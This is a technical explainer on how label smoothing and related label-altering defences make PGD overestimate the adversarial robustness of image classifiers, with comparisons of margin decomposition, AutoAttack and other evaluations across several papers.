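SOVR enlarges the margins of hard images, whereas label smoothing keeps all margins small. Ordinary labels give the true class a probability of 1. Smoothing moves some of that probability to the wrong classes, usually in equal shares, and the network learns to match the softened label. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way on unaltered images only. Its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 74.83%, compared with 51.24% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. But a margin attack with 20 specially chosen starting points reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%.

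### What smoothing does to the logits

With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\eta$, the label is $\eta/K$ for each wrong class and $1 - \eta + \eta/K$ for the true one. Let $m_i = z_y - z_i$ be the true class's lead over wrong class $i$. Fu and colleagues show that the cross-entropy then becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big) + \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{i \neq y} m_i$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which shrinks as the leads grow. The second term grows with them, so the loss is lowest at a finite lead. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_i = \eta/K$ for every wrong class. All the wrong classes therefore have the same logit, and the true class leads each of them by $\log(1 + K(1-\eta)/\eta)$. The ranges that Fu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are close to this prediction:

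| Smoothing factor | Predicted lead | Measured range of logits | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

A smaller lead does not by itself make a network easier or harder to fool. The equal logits of the wrong classes matter more. In the smoothed rows, the lowest logit is roughly minus a ninth of the highest, as it would be if the ten logits summed to zero. If they sum to zero for every image, and each wrong class has the same probability $p$, the cross-entropy gradient simplifies to

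$$\sum_{i \neq y} p\left(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y\right) = -10\,p\,\nabla z_y$$

The directions for the nine wrong classes cancel out, so PGD's gradient lowers the true class's logit without indicating which wrong class could overtake it. Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, and less well once an attack has moved the image.

### A test with and without smoothing

Ma and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing, using a smoothing factor of 0.5. They attacked the networks with PGD and with their own margin decomposition attack, which follows the two parts of the margin loss separately before combining them.

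| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Normal, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Ordinary adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 5.83 points under PGD and lowered it by 0.16 points under the stronger attack, a drop small enough to be chance. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks grew from 0.6 points to 6.6. Since only the labels changed, this is good evidence that smoothing can make PGD overestimate robustness. It is weaker evidence about why, because an attack can do better than PGD in several ways.

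### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss's gradient is the sum of $\nabla z_r$, which raises the runner-up's logit, and $-\nabla z_y$, which lowers the true class's logit. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term outweighs the other and sends the attack in a poor direction.

Their example has one input, two classes and a starting point of $x = 0$, which the attacker may change by up to 2. The true class is class 1. Ma and colleagues drew the example as a sketch, but these logits behave in the same way:

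$$z_2 = 1 - x, \qquad z_1 = \begin{cases} 2 - 1.2x & x \geq -0.5 \\ 2.6 & x < -0.5 \end{cases}$$

| $x$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.6 | 3 | +0.4 | Wrong |
| −0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | −1.1 | Correct |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Correct |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Correct |

At the starting point, moving left raises $z_2$ and moving right lowers $z_1$. The slope of $z_1$ is steeper, so margin PGD moves right and ends at $x = 2$, where the network still classifies the input correctly. An attack that only raises $z_2$ moves left and succeeds once $x$ is below −1.6.

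With only two classes, switching to cross-entropy or choosing a target would not change PGD's signed steps. Imbalance is therefore a separate problem from the mixing of many wrong classes in the cross-entropy gradient. In this example, a random start below −0.5 would avoid the imbalance problem.

Similarly, on an image from CIFAR-10, the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered the true class's logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed by first raising the logit it was supposed to lower.

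To measure imbalance on real images, Ma and colleagues look only at colour values where the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs. They add up the absolute values of the full margin gradient separately for the colour values where the runner-up's part is larger ($r_1$) and those where the true class's part is larger ($r_2$). The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

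Suppose the runner-up's part is $(1, -1, 2)$ on three colour values and the true class's part is $(-3, 2, -1)$. Their sum is $(-2, 1, 1)$. The true class's part has the larger magnitude on the first two values, so $r_2 = 3$, $r_1 = 1$, and $r_2/r_1 = 3$.

Smoothing raised this ratio in both normal and adversarial training, but more in normal training. Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training limits the effect because its altered images move towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the wrong classes' logits from becoming uniform. The ratio does not predict how robust a network is. The MART network had a higher ratio than Kim and Wang's but was over 11 percentage points more accurate under margin decomposition.

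### Following each part separately

The margin decomposition attack runs for 100 steps. For the first 20, it raises the highest wrong logit or lowers the true class's logit, switching between the two at each restart. For the other 80, it uses the full margin loss. The step size starts at 16 colour levels, the full width of the permitted range at 8/255, and falls smoothly to zero by the end of the first stage. It starts again at 16 levels for the second. A multi-target version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of each wrong class in turn.

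Ma and colleagues found the largest differences from PGD on three defences that alter labels. One is feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang proposed in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019). It makes training images without using their labels, by changing a whole batch at once so that the network's outputs for the batch move as far as possible from its outputs for the original batch. The distance is the smallest total difference that can be achieved by matching one set of outputs to the other. The network then trains on the changed images, with their labels smoothed by a factor of 0.5.

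Adversarial interpolation also trains on altered labels, which it pairs with images made by an interpolation scheme. The third defence, bilateral adversarial training, changes each label according to the network's current predictions.

| Training | PGD | CW | MultiTargeted | Multi-target DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 36.46% |
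| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 61.50% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 36.61% |
| Ordinary | 45.32% | 51.49% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.45% |

All three look far more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but are about 8 points less robust under AutoAttack. In these results, switching to the margin loss reveals none of this discrepancy. But the CW attack reported by Ma and colleagues is unusually weak on other networks too. Zhang and Wang themselves reported 68.6% accuracy for feature scattering under 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD and 60.6% under 100 steps of margin PGD. Croce and Hein's margin attack reduced accuracy on this network to 55.98%. That closed roughly a third of the gap between cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack, leaving accuracy almost 20 points above the AutoAttack figure.

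Trying every target class is not always enough either. A model trained with adversarial interpolation kept 66.30% accuracy under MultiTargeted, nearly 29 points more than under multi-target DLR. Both attacks target each wrong class, but the DLR attack's loss also includes other logits, and it uses Auto-PGD, which starts with much larger steps than the 0.8 levels MultiTargeted used in this test.

Smoothing alone probably does not account for gaps of 25 to 37 points, since it widened the gap by only 6 points in the controlled test. Zhang and Wang compared feature scattering with a version that used the labels to make its training images but was otherwise identical. Under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 68.6% with scattering and 54.5% without, so the scattering itself must have contributed much of the apparent gain.

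### Larger steps or a different loss?

Margin decomposition differs from PGD in its step size as well as its loss. Ma and colleagues tried first steps of 2 to 20 levels and found that larger ones clearly worked better. They also tested variants of the attack on the adversarial interpolation network. The standard version changed the classification of 45.18% of all test images from correct to incorrect. Leaving out the second stage reduced this to 44.53%, and putting the full margin loss first and the separate parts last reduced it to 43.17%. The figure for PGD was about 17%. So what the three variants share, including the large steps, matters much more than the order of the losses. Separating the effect of step size from that of the loss would require an attack that takes the same large steps but follows the full margin loss throughout, and this comparison is missing.

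Another experiment kept the step size at 2 levels and changed only the loss, and it showed that the choice of loss has its own effect. On the four networks with the most imbalanced gradients, 20 steps of raising the highest wrong logit fooled the network more often than 20 steps on the full margin loss. Lowering the true class's logit was about as effective as cross-entropy, which agrees with the simplified gradient for equal wrong classes.

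Output Diversified Initialization gives a rough idea of how much an attack can achieve without large steps. After two random initial steps, it follows the margin loss with a listed step size of 0.8 levels, the same as PGD's.

| Training | PGD | Output Diversified Initialization | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
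| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% |

The different starting point and the margin loss together accounted for between three quarters and nine tenths of the drop in accuracy from PGD to margin decomposition. Large steps could explain at most part of the remaining 3 to 6 points, unless they have the same effect as the better start. More random starts lowered accuracy much less. On 1,000 test images, 100 starts of 400 steps each lowered accuracy under PGD from 72.48% to 70.70% for adversarial interpolation, and from 68.64% to 64.10% for feature scattering.

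Step size seems to matter more for the network that Fu and colleagues trained on unaltered images with a smoothing factor of 0.9. Its accuracy was 64.01% under 10 PGD steps and 74.83% under 20 steps half as long. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin left accuracy at 74.10%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 6.86%, although it also took more steps.

### Altering labels as well as images

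Wang and Zhang observed in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) that adversarially trained networks have much smaller gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average squared size of the loss gradient was 3.8 after adversarial training and 395 after normal training. They reasoned that if the gradient became extremely small, gradient attacks would probably fail however many steps they took. Even if these attacks fail, adversarial examples can still exist unless the gradient stays small across the whole permitted region.

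Their method makes each training image with a single step towards the runner-up class, starting from a random point. It also takes a share $\varepsilon_y$ of the label away from the true class and divides it among the wrong ones. With $v_k = -\log p_k$, the new label for wrong class $k$ is

$$y'_k = \frac{\varepsilon_y}{K-1} \cdot \frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\bar{v} - v_{\min} + \gamma}$$

Here $v_{\min}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the smallest and average values of $v_k$ over the wrong classes, and $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01. Among the wrong classes, the runner-up gets almost no label weight and the least likely class gets the most. If all wrong classes are equally likely, the fraction equals 1 and the formula gives ordinary label smoothing. Training on these labels pushes the probabilities of unlikely wrong classes up towards those of the others, so the method probably evens out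 the wrong logits too.

Training on the altered images alone gave 43.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. Smoothed labels raised this to 53.3%, and the prediction-dependent labels to 55.3%. The margin loss lowered accuracy by only another 1 to 3 points in most of Wang and Zhang's comparisons. A later AutoAttack test gave 36.61%, which implies that most of the gain from altered labels was not robustness.

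On ImageNet, they compared their method with an earlier defence that adds denoising layers to the network. Both networks had 152 layers, and the perturbation limit was 16/255.

| Attack | Bilateral | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Untargeted, 100 steps | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Random target, 10 steps | 46.5% | 52.5% |
| Random target, 100 steps | 26.6% | 41.7% |

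The bilateral network was more accurate than the denoising network under untargeted attacks, but its lead shrank from 2.7 points to 0.1 when the attack ran for longer. Under random-target attacks it was 6 points less accurate after 10 steps and 15 points less accurate after 100. Wang and Zhang suggest that the denoising network did better there because it had trained on random-target attacks and with far more computing power. Its training used 30 attack steps per image on 128 graphics processors, compared with two steps on eight processors for the bilateral network.

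The bilateral network's altered labels may also have contributed. Suppose a ten-class network assigns 50% to the true class and about 5.6% to each other class. A targeted cross-entropy attack then gives a weight of 0.94 to raising the target's logit and only 0.5 to lowering the true class's logit. The attack's direction is closer to the first stage of margin decomposition than to untargeted PGD, so it could be relatively effective on networks with smoothed labels. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the training attack.

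### Does imbalance explain the effect?

Fu and colleagues consider imbalanced gradients too absolute an explanation for the effect of label smoothing. In their tests, changing the starting point helped the attacker most, followed by taking larger steps and then by changing the loss. They also ran the original Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 140/255. It reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.49% when it started from a black image, but only to 37.83% when it started from the original image. Images made to fool a separate, normally trained network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, compared with 85.15% for ordinary adversarial training. The smoothed network had many adversarial examples, but PGD failed to find them by following the network's own gradients.

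By contrast, in the tests by Ma and colleagues, images transferred from a normally trained network fooled networks trained with adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training only about 10% of the time. These networks also passed the other usual checks for obfuscated gradients. They then tried SPSA on the feature scattering network. It produced an error rate of 28.2% with the usual loss and 45.6% with the two-stage losses of margin decomposition. Since SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients directly, this difference supports Ma and colleagues' view that the problem was the direction in which the loss rises, not a fault in computing that direction.

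Measuring imbalance from logits also has a mathematical problem, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes both parts of the margin gradient but leaves the predictions, the cross-entropy and the margin loss unchanged. In the example with one input, adding $x$ to both logits makes $z_2$ constant. An attack that only raises $z_2$ then has no gradient to follow, although the classifier is the same. The same shift can change the imbalance ratio, so the ratio depends partly on an arbitrary feature of how training sets the logits.

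The attack of Xie and colleagues avoids this because it separates the two probabilities instead of the two logits, and probabilities don't change when all logits shift together. It was stronger than margin decomposition on all 29 highly ranked networks they tested, by up to 0.55 points. Margin decomposition lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2 points more than plain margin PGD on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. But switching from cross-entropy to the margin partway through worked about as well as margin decomposition on those networks and better on 8 of the 11 ImageNet networks. If severe imbalance were common among recent defences, following the separate logits should have had a clearer advantage. Ma and colleagues describe the first stage of margin decomposition as a way of finding good starting points, which is probably the best explanation of why it works on so many networks.

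### When smoothing does add robustness

Smoothed labels remain popular in adversarial training. Some methods take them from a second network's predictions, so the wrong classes receive unequal shares of the probability. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that such labels improve the best robust accuracy and reduce overfitting late in training, but that researchers lack a unified explanation for these effects.

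In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the amount of smoothing should depend on the image. They argue that adversarial training fits the hardest images only by memorising their labels, which harms accuracy on new images. Their method counts how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image during the first 90 passes through the data, then smooths the labels of hard images more. This is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT, which gives hard images more influence. For comparison, they also smoothed all labels equally, keeping the average amount of smoothing the same.

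The table shows the change relative to ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. Adaptive Auto Attack is similar to AutoAttack but faster, and STL-10 is another collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Uniform, PGD | Uniform, Adaptive Auto Attack | More for hard images, PGD | More for hard images, Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.76 | +0.19 | +1.99 | +2.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.44 | +0.31 | +3.28 | +1.97 |
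| SVHN | +13.32 | +3.24 | +23.65 | +6.81 |
| STL-10 | −0.83 | −1.07 | +1.78 | +1.63 |

Uniform smoothing did little under Adaptive Auto Attack, the stronger attack, except on SVHN, where it raised accuracy by 3 points, compared with 13 under PGD. Applying more smoothing to hard images improved accuracy under both attacks on every dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was slightly larger under Adaptive Auto Attack. Lee and colleagues also found gains of 1.1 to 2.9 points under Adaptive Auto Attack with TRADES. Smoothing can therefore make a network more robust, probably by reducing memorisation, while also making PGD less reliable. On SVHN, their method had 76.53% accuracy under PGD and 42.01% under Adaptive Auto Attack, so the gap grew from 18 points to 35 even though the network had become more robust.
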